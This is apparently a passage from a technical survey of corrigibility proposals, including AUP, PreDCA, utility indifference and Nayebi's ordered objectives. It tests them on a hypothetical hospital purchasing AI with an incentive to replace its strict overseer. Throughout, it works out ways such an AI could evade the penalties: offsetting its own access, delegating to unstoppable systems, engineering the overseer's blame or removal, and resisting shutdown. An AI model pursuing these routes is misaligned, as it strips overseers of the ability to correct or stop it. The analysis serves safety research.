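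The percentages show how often an effect occurred across environments, not how large it was. The simulated people followed fixed policies, whereas a real bystander might complain, move the boxes back or ask the user to intervene. The assistant couldn't change its user, so the experiments don't test whether it would have an incentive to. They do suggest what might happen to Ada if she lost her place on the roster but still worked at the hospital.

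Yang and colleagues mention an objective that would include the bystander by adding $\lambda$ times the bystander's empowerment to the user's, but they don't study it. Effective empowerment is never negative, so an AI with this objective would gain nothing by dropping the bystander, unlike one that maximised $P$. But it could still disempower the bystander to benefit the user. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an action that gave the user 1 bit and took 5 bits from the bystander would raise the total by half a bit.

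## Do attainable-utility penalties stop an AI from changing its overseer?

A designer who can't decide whose interests to add up could keep the AI's task unchanged and penalize side effects, including effects on who oversees it. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a penalty of this kind, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). They assume that designers will often give an AI the wrong reward function and correct it later. The correction comes too late if, for example, a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. An AI that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the right one.

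The designers choose a set of *auxiliary goals*, which are reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ that don't have to include the correct one. For each goal, $Q_{R_i}(s, a)$ is the attainable utility: the most the AI could expect to achieve if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares this with $\varnothing$, doing nothing for one step:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

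The AI then maximises its task reward minus a scaled version of the penalty:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Dividing by the total attainable utility makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary goals. The weight $\lambda$ roughly reflects how wrong the designers think the task reward might be. Every $Q$ in these formulas measures what the AI could attain, so Ada's power counts only if it affects the AI's.

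### A more lenient overseer

Turner and colleagues don't discuss a change of overseer, so the following cases apply their formula to one, with invented numbers.

Suppose Ada will decide tonight whether to shut the AI down for good, and there is a 50% chance that she will. If Ben has the seat by then, the chance is 10%. The AI can attain 1 for each auxiliary goal if it is still running tomorrow and 0 if it isn't, so its attainable utility is 0.5 with Ada and 0.9 with Ben. Its task is also worth 1 if it survives, so installing Ben raises the expected task reward by 0.4. The scaled penalty is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8, and the replacement incentive is

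$$0.4 - 0.8\lambda,$$

which is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

The absolute value matters here because Ben's leniency increases attainable utility. A penalty on decreases alone would be 0, and the AI would install him whatever the value of $\lambda$. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute difference for a similar reason. They wanted to penalize an AI for hiding in the factory when doing nothing would lead to shutdown, because hiding makes it better able to pursue almost any goal.

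If Ada leaves the AI running with probability $q$, the penalty blocks the replacement when $\lambda$ is greater than $q$. Ben's leniency cancels out of this threshold. A given $\lambda$ therefore protects strict overseers, who have a low $q$, better than lenient ones.

The threshold rises with the amount of work at stake. If surviving the night is worth 10 to the task instead of 1, installing Ben gains 4, but the scaled penalty is still $0.8\lambda$, so $\lambda$ has to exceed 5. An ordinary order that changed the AI's attainable utilities by a tenth would then incur a penalty of 0.5, which might be more than the order was worth. In Turner and colleagues' simulations, an AI with $\lambda$ above 1 never reached its goal, because doing so ended the episode and with it the chance to pursue anything else.

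*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises AUP for having no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often the AI will cause harm. Its alternative adjusts $\lambda$ while the AI runs, to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Limiting a long-run rate may not help much with a one-time event, such as Ada's removal. If the overseer counted the undesirable outcomes, an undemanding Ben would also report fewer of them, and the AI could end up with a smaller penalty.

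### Testing the penalty on an off-switch

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. In one, the AI could reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch, so the best outcome was for it to leave the task unfinished and accept shutdown. The full version of AUP did this with $\lambda = 0.67$ and 30 random auxiliary goals. The version that penalised only decreases in attainable utility disabled the switch.

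A simpler version that looked one step ahead also disabled the switch, for a reason that would also matter for appointments. Suppose Ada will make her decision tomorrow night, so the AI could install Ben today or tomorrow. If it does nothing today, an AI pursuing an auxiliary goal would install him tomorrow, so its attainable utility after doing nothing is already 0.9 and the penalty for installing Ben today is 0. In Turner and colleagues' example, with the discount factor from their experiments, disabling the switch early incurs a penalty of 1 instead of about 250.

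Their remedy is to simulate the AI continuing to do nothing, for up to nine steps in the experiments, and compare attainable utilities at the end. In the hospital, this restores the difference between 0.5 and 0.9, provided the simulation runs past Ada's decision. A nine-day simulation would be too short if she reviews the AI once a quarter.

### An overseer who is easier to satisfy

Now suppose Ben would shut the AI down as often as Ada would, but his wishes are easier to satisfy. The AI can pursue its auxiliary goals equally well with either of them, so the penalty is 0. Under occupant-at-the-time scoring, replacing Ada raises the task reward from 0.60 to 0.95, a net gain of 0.35 for any value of $\lambda$.

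This calculation assumes that the auxiliary goals concern things like stock levels, which don't depend on who is in charge. In the gridworlds, each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. If the hospital's state includes the overseer's name, some of these goals will favour Ada and others Ben by chance. Suppose each overseer leads to only one possible outcome, and the AI can't reverse the appointment. The average difference is then 1/3 and the average attainable utility with Ada is 1/2, so the scaled penalty is $0.67\lambda$, and a $\lambda$ above about 0.53 stops the AI from replacing her.

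But this protection weakens as the AI becomes more capable. If the AI can choose among ten outcomes with either overseer, the best outcome for a random goal will be almost equally good under both. The scaled penalty falls to about $0.10\lambda$, so $\lambda$ has to exceed 3.7. If the AI could easily put Ada back, the penalty would almost disappear.

### Choosing the baseline

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Turner and colleagues also tried two other baselines, and each gives the AI a reason to interfere in the choice of its overseer.

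One baseline is the starting state. Suppose the hospital board has properly appointed the lenient Ben, who will take over today unless the AI obstructs him. Accepting him raises the AI's attainable utility from 0.5, its value this morning when Ada was in charge, to 0.9. The AI incurs a penalty of $0.8\lambda$ for something the board did, and if $\lambda$ is above 0.5, it does better by keeping Ada. In one gridworld, the version of the agent with this baseline similarly stopped a pallet that was already on its way to someone.

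The other baseline is the state that would have resulted if the AI had never acted. This accounts for the board's decisions, but it keeps penalizing the AI for as long as the difference lasts. In Turner and colleagues' example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be destroyed so that the penalty stops. An AI with this baseline could install Ben just long enough for him to approve a large contract, then bring Ada back.

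With AUP's own baseline, the AI incurs no penalty for accepting the board's choice but can incur a large one for obstructing it. If the board is replacing Ben with Ada, doing nothing leads to an attainable utility of 0.5 and keeping Ben leads to 0.9, so the penalty for keeping him is again $0.8\lambda$. A $\lambda$ above 0.5 stops the AI both from blocking a stricter overseer and from removing one.

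If Ben will replace Ada as overseer this afternoon anyway, the AI gains nothing by installing him this morning, but it isn't penalized for it. It also isn't penalized for inventing a scandal about Ada on her last day, unless the scandal changes what the AI can attain.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found that an AI rewarded for its ability to complete possible future tasks may similarly interfere when other people's actions would make those tasks impossible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore leave out any task that wouldn't be achievable by default, and prove that, when there are no chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere. At the hospital, tasks that need Ada's approval would stop counting once her retirement was settled.

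### Ways around the penalty

The AI could avoid the penalty for installing Ben by cancelling out the effect on its attainable utility. Suppose that in the same move, it gives up most of its access to hospital systems but keeps everything it needs for its task. If it can now pursue each auxiliary goal only about 56% as well, its attainable utility with Ben is 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5, the same as with Ada. The penalty is then 0, and the AI still gains 0.4 from Ben's leniency.

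The AI could also delegate by setting up another purchasing system that works only on the assigned task and that Ada can't switch off. Ada would keep her position, but the task would get done whatever she decided. Because she could still shut down the original AI, and it couldn't redirect the new system towards the auxiliary goals, its attainable utility would stay at 0.5. If the task reward counts the new system's purchases, the AI would gain 0.5 without incurring a penalty.

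Turner reports that AUP also works in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules. He describes AUP as a way to reduce an AI's impact. The same thesis contains the theorems about power-seeking, and Turner acknowledges that it offers no method that reliably prevents AI systems from seeking power.

### Measuring what people can attain

A penalty could instead be based on what people are able to achieve. The non-obstruction standard that Carey and Everitt analyse does this. For a chosen set $\mathcal{G}$ of goals, it requires

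$$V_P(\text{on}) \ge V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \in \mathcal{G}.$$

Here $V_P$ is what the human would attain, with the AI on or off, if they pursued $P$. This is a test of the AI's policy, not a method for training one, and it doesn't require the AI to know the human's goal.

Suppose Ada can attain a utility of 0.8 for each of her purchasing goals with the AI's help, or 0.3 by placing orders herself with the AI off. If the AI replaces her with Ben as its overseer and her attainable utility falls to 0.1, the AI fails the test. If Ben usually grants his colleagues' requests and she can still attain 0.4, the AI passes, although she has lost half of what she had. The test only requires that she be no worse off than she would be with the AI off. If "the human" means whoever currently oversees the AI, the test compares what Ben can attain with the AI to what Ada could attain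 without it, and the AI will probably pass.

Adding "Ada holds the seat" to $\mathcal{G}$ would rule out the replacement directly. The board could still dismiss her, because it would have done so with the AI off. But an honest report of fraud would fail the test if the board would never have discovered the fraud on its own.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, train an AI to take account of how well other people will do after it has finished its work. The other people follow fixed policies. The AI has a set of possible value functions $V$ for them, with probabilities $P(V)$, and when it finishes in state $s'$ its task reward increases by a weight times one of three quantities. The weight is a "caring coefficient". The quantities are the expected value of $V(s')$, the lowest possible value, or a version that penalises only harm:

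$$\sum_V P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. An improvement for someone earns nothing in this last version, but a loss counts in full.

Their formulas don't mention a change of overseer. If we apply them to Ada and Ben with equal probabilities, and the AI satisfies whoever is not in charge at 0.10, the results are:

| Quantity | Ada keeps the seat | AI installs Ben | Change |
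|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.350 | 0.525 | +0.175 |
| Lowest value | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Harm only | 0.350 | 0.100 | −0.250 |

Unlike AUP with ordinary auxiliary goals, the harm-only version discourages the AI from looking for someone easier to satisfy. If we ignore discounting, a caring coefficient above 1.4 is enough to outweigh the 0.35 that the AI would gain in task reward.

But this depends on Ada having a value function of her own. If there is only one, belonging to whoever holds the seat, its value rises from 0.60 to 0.95 and the AI incurs no penalty. The AI also avoids a penalty if one function adds up everyone's interests, because Ben gains more than Ada loses. In a 2021 preprint of the same paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an AI might still cause harm and do just enough good to counterbalance it. For example, the hospital AI could remove Ada and arrange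 a severance package that brings her future value back up to 0.60.

The starting state is a poor baseline here too. If the board appoints Ben, Ada's loss lowers the AI's score by the same 0.25, so a caring coefficient large enough to stop the AI from removing her would also make it obstruct her successor. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say their method can use other baselines, including those Krakovna and colleagues proposed. They also say an AI may avoid finishing so that it is never penalized for harm, but prove that it will finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is always possible. A purchasing AI that gets some reward for each order wouldn't meet those conditions.

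In a simulated kitchen, this method sometimes avoided more harm than a method that assumed everyone else had the AI's abilities. The AI couldn't choose who would use the kitchen next, so the simulation doesn't test whether it would try to.

### Harm through false beliefs

An AI might also get Ada replaced by changing what people believe. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, extends the method to a human who can see only part of the situation. In one experiment, a sign is the only indication that the floor is wet. A robot that ignores the human's limited view knocks over the sign, and the human slips and loses 10. With their method, the robot takes a longer route and leaves the sign standing.

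False beliefs matter to this AI only if they reduce someone's expected reward. It would have a reason not to hide a hearing from Ada if she would lose her job by missing it. But if the board members do equally well with either overseer, its only reason not to lie to them about Ada is the harm to her.

The method can also encourage an AI to hide information. In another experiment, an open cupboard contains food that has expired, but the human doesn't know this. The robot closes the cupboard so that the human won't see the food and eat it. An AI that cared about Ada's future value in this way would have a reason to conceal her fraud from the board.

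### If the AI learns its objective later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gave the idea behind AUP a more formal basis. In its *delayed-specification assistance game*, the AI can't learn more about the true reward function until the human fully reveals it at a random time.

If the human has the same probability $p$ of revealing it at every step, the AI should meanwhile maximise

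$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s_i)\big]\Big),$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions, $V^*_R(s)$ is the most the AI could achieve for reward function $R$ from state $s$, and $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state that would result from following a default policy. The AI gives up some expected reward now to stay able to pursue whatever the human eventually asks for. The fraction acts like $\lambda$. If $p = 0.5$ it is 1, and if $p = 0.1$ it is only about 0.11, so an AI that expects to hear sooner should be more careful.

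Unlike AUP, this formula has no absolute value, so it rewards the AI for becoming more capable. For the lenient Ben, with $p = 0.5$, attainable utility rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds 0.4 to the 0.4 the AI already gains in task reward. The incentive to install him is then +0.8, compared with −0.4 under AUP with $\lambda = 1$.

The game never gives the AI this choice. The human's messages don't affect the state of the world, and the AI can't affect when they arrive. So it could lock Ada out of the building and still expect to receive her truthful messages on schedule. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an AI maximising its own power may prevent people from correcting it, or may go somewhere they can't easily reach.

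One experiment compared AUP with an ordinary AI in two of the earlier gridworlds, one where the AI could wedge a crate in a corner and one where it could bump into a person. It measured how well each AI would do if it learned its true objective after ten steps. Across 1,000 random objectives, AUP did better on 78% in the crate world but on only 49% in the world with the person. AUP did much better when the true objective penalised the side effect. Neither world included an off-switch.

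A version of AUP without the absolute value produced the same behaviour in these two worlds, but it wouldn't at the hospital. It would still penalise the AI for installing a lenient Ben, but for random auxiliary goals that depend on who holds the seat, the gains and losses would cancel on average, and Ada would lose the protection the absolute value gave her. Turner and colleagues didn't derive AUP as a solution to their game, and they call choosing the baseline and how to measure the difference "more of an art than a science".

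### Nayebi's ordered objectives

A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalties described so far. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi combines five objectives and weights them so that this can't happen. The paper uses a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which the AI can also send messages. The last column of the table is an inference about what would change if the AI made Ben its principal.

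| Objective, highest priority first | What the AI gets | Effect of installing Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | None, if it waits for Ben as it did for Ada |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing whether the switch would work | None, because Ben's switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, otherwise −1 | None, if it argues for him honestly |
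| Caution | A penalty, based on AUP, for changing auxiliary quantities | Depends on the quantities |
| Task | The ordinary reward | Higher, if he is more lenient or easier to satisfy |

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no avoidable impact, and only then pursues the task. This protects Ada well while she is the human in the game, because the AI would have to propose her removal to her and wait for an answer. Because the AI always waits, it also has no reason to prefer an overseer with worse information so that it can act alone.

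But the AI doesn't have to ask before it sends a message. It would still satisfy the first three objectives if it made a true remark about Ada's mistakes in a routine report that the board also reads. If the caution objective doesn't penalize the result, whether the AI makes the remark depends on the task reward.

Nayebi suggests an auxiliary quantity for the highest chance of shutdown that any behaviour by the surroundings could produce. This quantity doesn't change when Ben replaces Ada, because Ben could press the switch, even if he never would. A designer could instead use the predicted chance of a press, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the earlier example. Nayebi's other suggested quantity, which records whether anyone has changed the AI's values, stays the same, so the average change across the two is 0.2. With weights of 19, 13, 12, 11 and 1, the AI would lose 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 by replacing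 Ada. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1, the AI can't gain more than 2, so it would leave Ada in place.

Corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee that the human benefits. To guarantee a net benefit, Nayebi relies on Carey and Everitt's result and assumes that the overseer is vigilant and that shutting down at the start wouldn't be harmful on average. None of the five objectives rewards the AI for keeping its overseer vigilant. If Ben replaced Ada and approved everything, the AI would still defer, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

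Nayebi also gives a result for many rounds, which allows for errors in what the AI has learned and in its planning. The probability of any failure is at most the total error multiplied by two factors. One depends on the weights, and the other is

$$1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}$$

for $T$ rounds. The theorem also requires the weights to differ by margins larger than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of all five weights, with the weight on the task multiplied by the largest possible task reward. One of these margins is always smaller than the weight on caution. That weight is less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$, because the three weights above it are larger, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the factor is 111 for three rounds and more than a billion for ten. The theorem therefore gives Ada little assurance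 over a long deployment unless the errors are extremely small.

The multi-round version addresses delegation by requiring any system the AI creates to have the same five objectives, so the new system would also wait for approval and shut down on request. But the requirement doesn't specify whose approval, and a new overseer may be able to rewrite the objectives. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily modified AI will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

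## Which design assumptions remove the incentive, and at what cost?

Attainable-utility penalties and Nayebi's weights leave the AI's incentive to change its overseer in place and are meant to outweigh it. Soares and colleagues object to such designs, comparing them to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil. They argue that an AI that stands to gain from misleading its programmers will search for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover, and they consider code that runs such a search dangerous even if everyone expects the search to fail.

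The proposals below are meant to remove the incentive itself. The hospital calculations apply the proposals' formulas to a change of principal, and that application is an inference in each case.

### Finding the principal in the past

Designers could settle who the principal is before the AI exists. Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way to do this called PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The AI infers who its user is from its model of the world, including the time before anyone switched it on, rather than relying on what anyone tells it.

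It first looks for *precursors*, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. This requires a test for what counts as an agent and what that agent wants. Let $q(U)$ be the share of randomly chosen policies that would do at least as well as the agent's own policy by the utility function $U$, and let $K(U)$ be the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$. The probability that the agent has this utility function is then

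$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{q(U)}.$$

Suppose 1 in 1,024 random policies would get cheap, ethical gloves as reliably as Ada's policy does, and the goal of getting them takes 6 bits to describe. That goal's weight is 1,024/64 = 16. The goal "do exactly what Ada did" fits her behaviour better, perhaps with a $q$ of 1 in $2^{30}$, but if it takes 40 bits to describe, its weight is $2^{30}/2^{40}$, or about 0.001. The gloves goal has the higher weight, so the AI concludes that Ada wants the gloves.

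Next, the AI rules out precursors that can't be its user, such as a cat that could have chewed through the power cable or aliens that could have invaded Earth long ago. Kosoy suggests picking the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI, which would usually be the person who reads its output. The AI then maximises the utility function that person had before the AI existed.

The AI can't alter the past, so it can't make new wishes count by installing Ben as principal or by changing Ada's mind. The incentives are the same as under first-occupant scoring, except that the AI has to identify the first occupant itself.

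The definition may identify the wrong principal. If Ada took the seat a month after the AI started work, she may not be a precursor, and the AI might serve the engineer who tested it. The definition can also miss the engineer. If the AI's model implies that the engineer was certain to build it, a world in which the engineer doesn't build it contradicts the model, and the test gives no clear answer. Kosoy suggests also running the test on slightly vaguer versions of the model.

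The preference for simple explanations creates another risk. The AI may find it simpler to suppose that it is in a simulation than that the whole physical universe exists. Whoever runs the simulation would then count as a precursor. Kosoy proposes discarding any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. She also conjectures that an AI in close contact with its user would come to share the user's beliefs about the world, which would rule out such hypotheses.

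Ben might also plant old emails that make him look like the original user, since the AI can know the past only from surviving evidence. Defenders of PreDCA reply that a very capable AI would notice much other evidence that doesn't fit the emails, but this is less reassuring about an AI of ordinary ability.

The AI gains 0.45 by obstructing Ben's proper appointment, as it does under first-occupant scoring. It would accept him only if a breach of the board's authority would have mattered by more than 0.45 to Ada as she was before the launch. The hospital could install a fresh copy after appointing Ben, and that copy might identify him as its user. But the old copy would have a reason to prevent the replacement. Kosoy lists incorrigibility among the weaknesses of her proposal. Once the AI is confident that it has the right utility function, it defers to people only as far as that function requires.

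In her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy renames PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" and calls it a hypothesised protocol. She says that most of the work on her wider research programme lies ahead. PreDCA depends on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, her theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Under the theory's monotonicity principle, an agent can never prefer that a computation not happen. Human preferences appear to conflict with this principle, since someone who wants there to be no suffering seems to prefer that some computations not happen. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knows requires accepting something philosophically strange.

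### Asking who would have held the seat by default

PreDCA gives the board no way to change the AI's principal. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a reward that can respond to the board's decisions without responding to the AI's manipulation of them. This reward depends on what would have happened if the AI had always followed a chosen default policy.

Let $X$ be the event that Ben gets the seat, $\pi_0$ the default policy, $s$ the state of the world at the start and $h$ the history so far. The weight on Ben's wishes is

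$$w(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, P(X \mid s, \pi_0),$$

and Ada's wishes get the remaining $1 - w(h)$. What the AI does can teach it more about the starting state, but can't change that state or what the default policy would have led to. The paper proves that an event defined in this way is unriggable.

Suppose that when the AI starts, the board has either already decided to replace Ada or hasn't. Under the default policy, Ben gets the seat with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If the AI thinks the two cases are equally likely, Ben's weight is 0.5. Reading board minutes that make a prior decision 80% likely raises the weight to 0.74, and reading minutes that make it 20% likely lowers it to 0.26. The AI expects the weight to average 0.5 whether or not it reads the minutes. Forging the minutes wouldn't change the weight, because the AI would know they were forged.

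The incentive depends a good deal on the default policy, and even a default that looks passive can give the AI a reason to remove its principal. Suppose the default is to buy nothing. The hospital would have run out of gloves, and there is an 80% chance that the board would have replaced Ada with Ben as a result. In reality the AI buys the gloves and Ada's job is safe, but Ben's wishes still have a weight of 0.8. Serving Ada is worth 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20 per period, while serving Ben is worth 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.78. If Ada checks the orders closely enough to make the AI serve her, the AI gains 0.58 per period, before costs, by replacing her with Ben.

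If the default is to buy as usual, Ada keeps most of the weight, but the designers must decide what "as usual" includes. If the board dismisses Ada because of the AI's fraud report, the AI then serves Ben only if the default policy includes such reports.

The answer also depends on how the AI models chance. Suppose the board settles a tied vote by tossing a coin, and Ben wins. One model treats the result as already fixed in the starting state, so seeing it raises Ben's weight to 1. Another treats the toss as a later chance event that could have gone either way under the default policy, so his weight stays at 0.5 permanently. Both models predict the same observations, so data can't show which to use. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* notes that the definition depends on the chosen model of the environment.

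Armstrong and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty for rewards that an agent can't influence. If a learning process involves "asking a parent", its designers have to define "asking" and "parent". At the hospital, they would have to define "holds the seat" precisely enough for the AI to recognise it in both the real world and a counterfactual one.

### Compensating the AI for the change

Designers could let the AI's principal change, instead of fixing it, and adjust the AI's utility to offset whatever it would gain or lose from the change. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI if it turned against humanity. A capable AI would first try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI value worlds where the explosives go off exactly as much as worlds where they don't.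 Designers could do this without understanding the rest of the AI's utility function.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied the idea to a change of values. If the AI's utility function changes from $u$ to $v$, its utility afterwards becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{change}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no change}].$$

The second term subtracts what the AI expects to get from the new utility function, and the third adds what it would have expected from the old one. Both terms are constant after the change, so the AI then acts to maximize $v$.

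Suppose the change is Ben replacing Ada in period two. The AI expects 0.95 from satisfying Ben and would have expected 0.60 from satisfying Ada, so its score under Ben is 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.60 = 0.60. With interference costing 0.05 as before, the two-period totals are:

| What the board wants | AI leaves the seat alone | AI interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Ada stays | 1.20 | 1.15, by installing Ben |
| Ben takes over | 1.20 | 1.15, by keeping Ada |

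Apart from the cost, the AI gains nothing in either direction. The result would be the same if Ben were harder to satisfy than Ada, because whatever the AI expects from him cancels out. Even if the AI wrongly expected 0.99 from Ben, it would subtract 0.99. But if the designers set the deduction at 0.35 in advance and the AI found a way to get 0.45 from serving Ben, it would gain 0.10 before costs.

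The method needs some chance that the change fails at the last moment. Otherwise "no change" refers to worlds the AI knows are impossible, and the calculation may divide zero by zero. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement or something similarly random, so the AI can't learn the result beforehand or shift the odds. The hospital could have a random number generator block one appointment in a million.

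Before the change, the AI behaves as if this rare block were certain. Suppose Ada retires tomorrow, and an order is worth 0.3 to her if the AI places it today or 0.5 if it waits until next week. The AI waits, but by next week it is working for Ben, so it never places the order. The AI also doesn't care about Ben's interests before the change. It would sign a contract that gains Ada 0.01 and loses Ben 0.50, because Ben's loss lowers both $v$ and the amount that the AI subtracts. Armstrong says this willingness to sacrifice future values for a tiny present gain may be undesirable, but indifference requires it.

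Soares and colleagues analysed a version of the same compensation for a shutdown button. They proved that the AI won't sacrifice anything, however small, to change the probability that someone presses the button. But it also won't sacrifice anything to keep its safeguards working. In their example, an AI writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. If it takes even slightly more effort to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, the AI leaves this feature out. The purchasing AI would similarly build an ordering system that ignored the occupant of the seat if this saved it 0.01, since the compensation covers any loss that the system might cause after a handover.

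The other objection concerns changes that coincide with bad news. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it only watches the toss. But the AI can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press rises to 10, and the compensation raises the AI's utility after a press to 10 as well.

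Suppose one of the hospital's suppliers has a 50% chance of failing. Ada's satisfaction will be 0.20 if it fails and 1.00 if it doesn't, an average of 0.60. The AI could arrange for Ada to lose her seat only if the supplier fails. Her satisfaction would then be 1.00 whenever she kept the seat, so the AI would also receive 1.00 in compensation when she lost it. The AI would gain 0.40 on average by making her take the blame for the failure. An AI that couldn't influence appointments directly might threaten to do something destructive after bad news, so that the board would have to remove her.

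Soares and colleagues think a different kind of hypothetical reasoning might repair this second fault, but they consider the first harder to fix. They say Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors but still makes an AI act as if it had false beliefs, which leads it to take bad gambles. Armstrong suggests a small adjustment may resolve their concerns. Holtman later built an agent and proved that, within stated boundary conditions, it meets their five requirements and a sixth.

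Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, sets a higher standard than indifference. The AI should have an incentive to maintain the switch that changes its goal, but no incentive to use it or to stop others from using it. An indifferent AI has no reason to protect the switch, and Armstrong warns that it might take the switch apart if it needed the materials.

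Armstrong also wants an AI to resist illegitimate changes to its values, but the compensation does not distinguish these from legitimate ones. If a forged letter of appointment triggered the same procedure as a real one, the AI would have no reason to prevent the forgery.

### Building a goal that accepts updates

The trick with the supplier works because the compensation depends on what the AI expects *if no change happens*. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses what the AI expects *if it refuses the change*. The method turns an existing goal into one that accepts updates, in four steps:

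1. Give the AI the option of rejecting any update at no cost. Each of its choices now consists of an ordinary action and a decision to accept or reject.
2. Estimate the long-run value of each ordinary action by the original goal, assuming that the AI rejects updates.
3. Reward the AI immediately with this value, whether or not it really rejects them.
4. Add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting.

The new reward is therefore

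$$R_C(s, a, i) = Q_G(s, a, \text{reject}) + \delta i,$$

where $Q_G$ is the long-run value by the original goal $G$, and $i$ is 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting. The discount factor is 0, because the reward for each step already includes the future.

Suppose the AI's original goal is to satisfy Ada, and Ben's appointment is an update that would replace that goal with satisfying Ben. If the AI rejected the update, it could keep satisfying Ada at 0.60.

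| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally and accept | 0.70 | 1.20 + δ |
| Work normally and reject | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Lose the paperwork and accept | 1.15 | 1.15 + δ |
| Lose the paperwork and reject | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The transformed goal favours working normally and accepting Ben. Obstruction loses 0.05 and gains nothing that the AI couldn't get by rejecting him without any loss, and the bonus makes accepting him better than rejecting him. Blaming Ada for a failed supplier gains nothing either, because if the AI rejected the update that followed, it would still have the failed supplier and Ada's satisfaction of 0.20.

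Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the AI's best actions are the same as they would be if its goal were certain to persist. Until an update arrives, the AI also performs as well as it would have with the original goal. The proofs assume that avoiding updates has no value in itself under the original goal, and the performance result also assumes that the world responds the same way whatever the AI's goal is.

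Whether a change of principal counts as an update depends on how the designers write the goal. If the original goal is to satisfy *whoever holds the seat*, Ben's appointment is an event in the world rather than an update, so the transformation preserves whatever behaviour the original goal favoured. The AI would still gain 0.30 by installing him, as it did under occupant-at-the-time scoring. To remove that incentive, the designers have to write Ada's wishes into the goal and replace them through an update when she leaves.

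Even then, Ben's arrival changes more than the AI's goal. If he will reject the orders Ada would have wanted, refusing the update can't protect her wishes, and the AI gains 0.45 by obstructing him, like the AI that plans afresh for each occupant. It still meets Hudson's definition, since it would obstruct him even if its goal were certain to persist. Armstrong's compensation avoids this problem if it covers the whole change of occupant.

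Hudson leaves designers to define the "proper channels" through which updates may come. If only a letter from the board counts, the AI accepts Ben's goals when the board appoints him. But Ben can send a proper update even after gaining the seat by fraud if the designers count instructions from whoever holds it. Disrupting the channel must also have some downside for the AI, because the transformed goal gives it no reason to avoid a disruption that has none.

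An extended version for successor systems lets the AI reject updates to every system it creates and every system those systems create. It also adds a large penalty for creating a system without the same property. Hudson proves that the resulting goal passes on corrigibility, but assumes a known list of the actions that would create unsafe successors. In practice, designers would have to decide when a script or a contractor's software counts as one.

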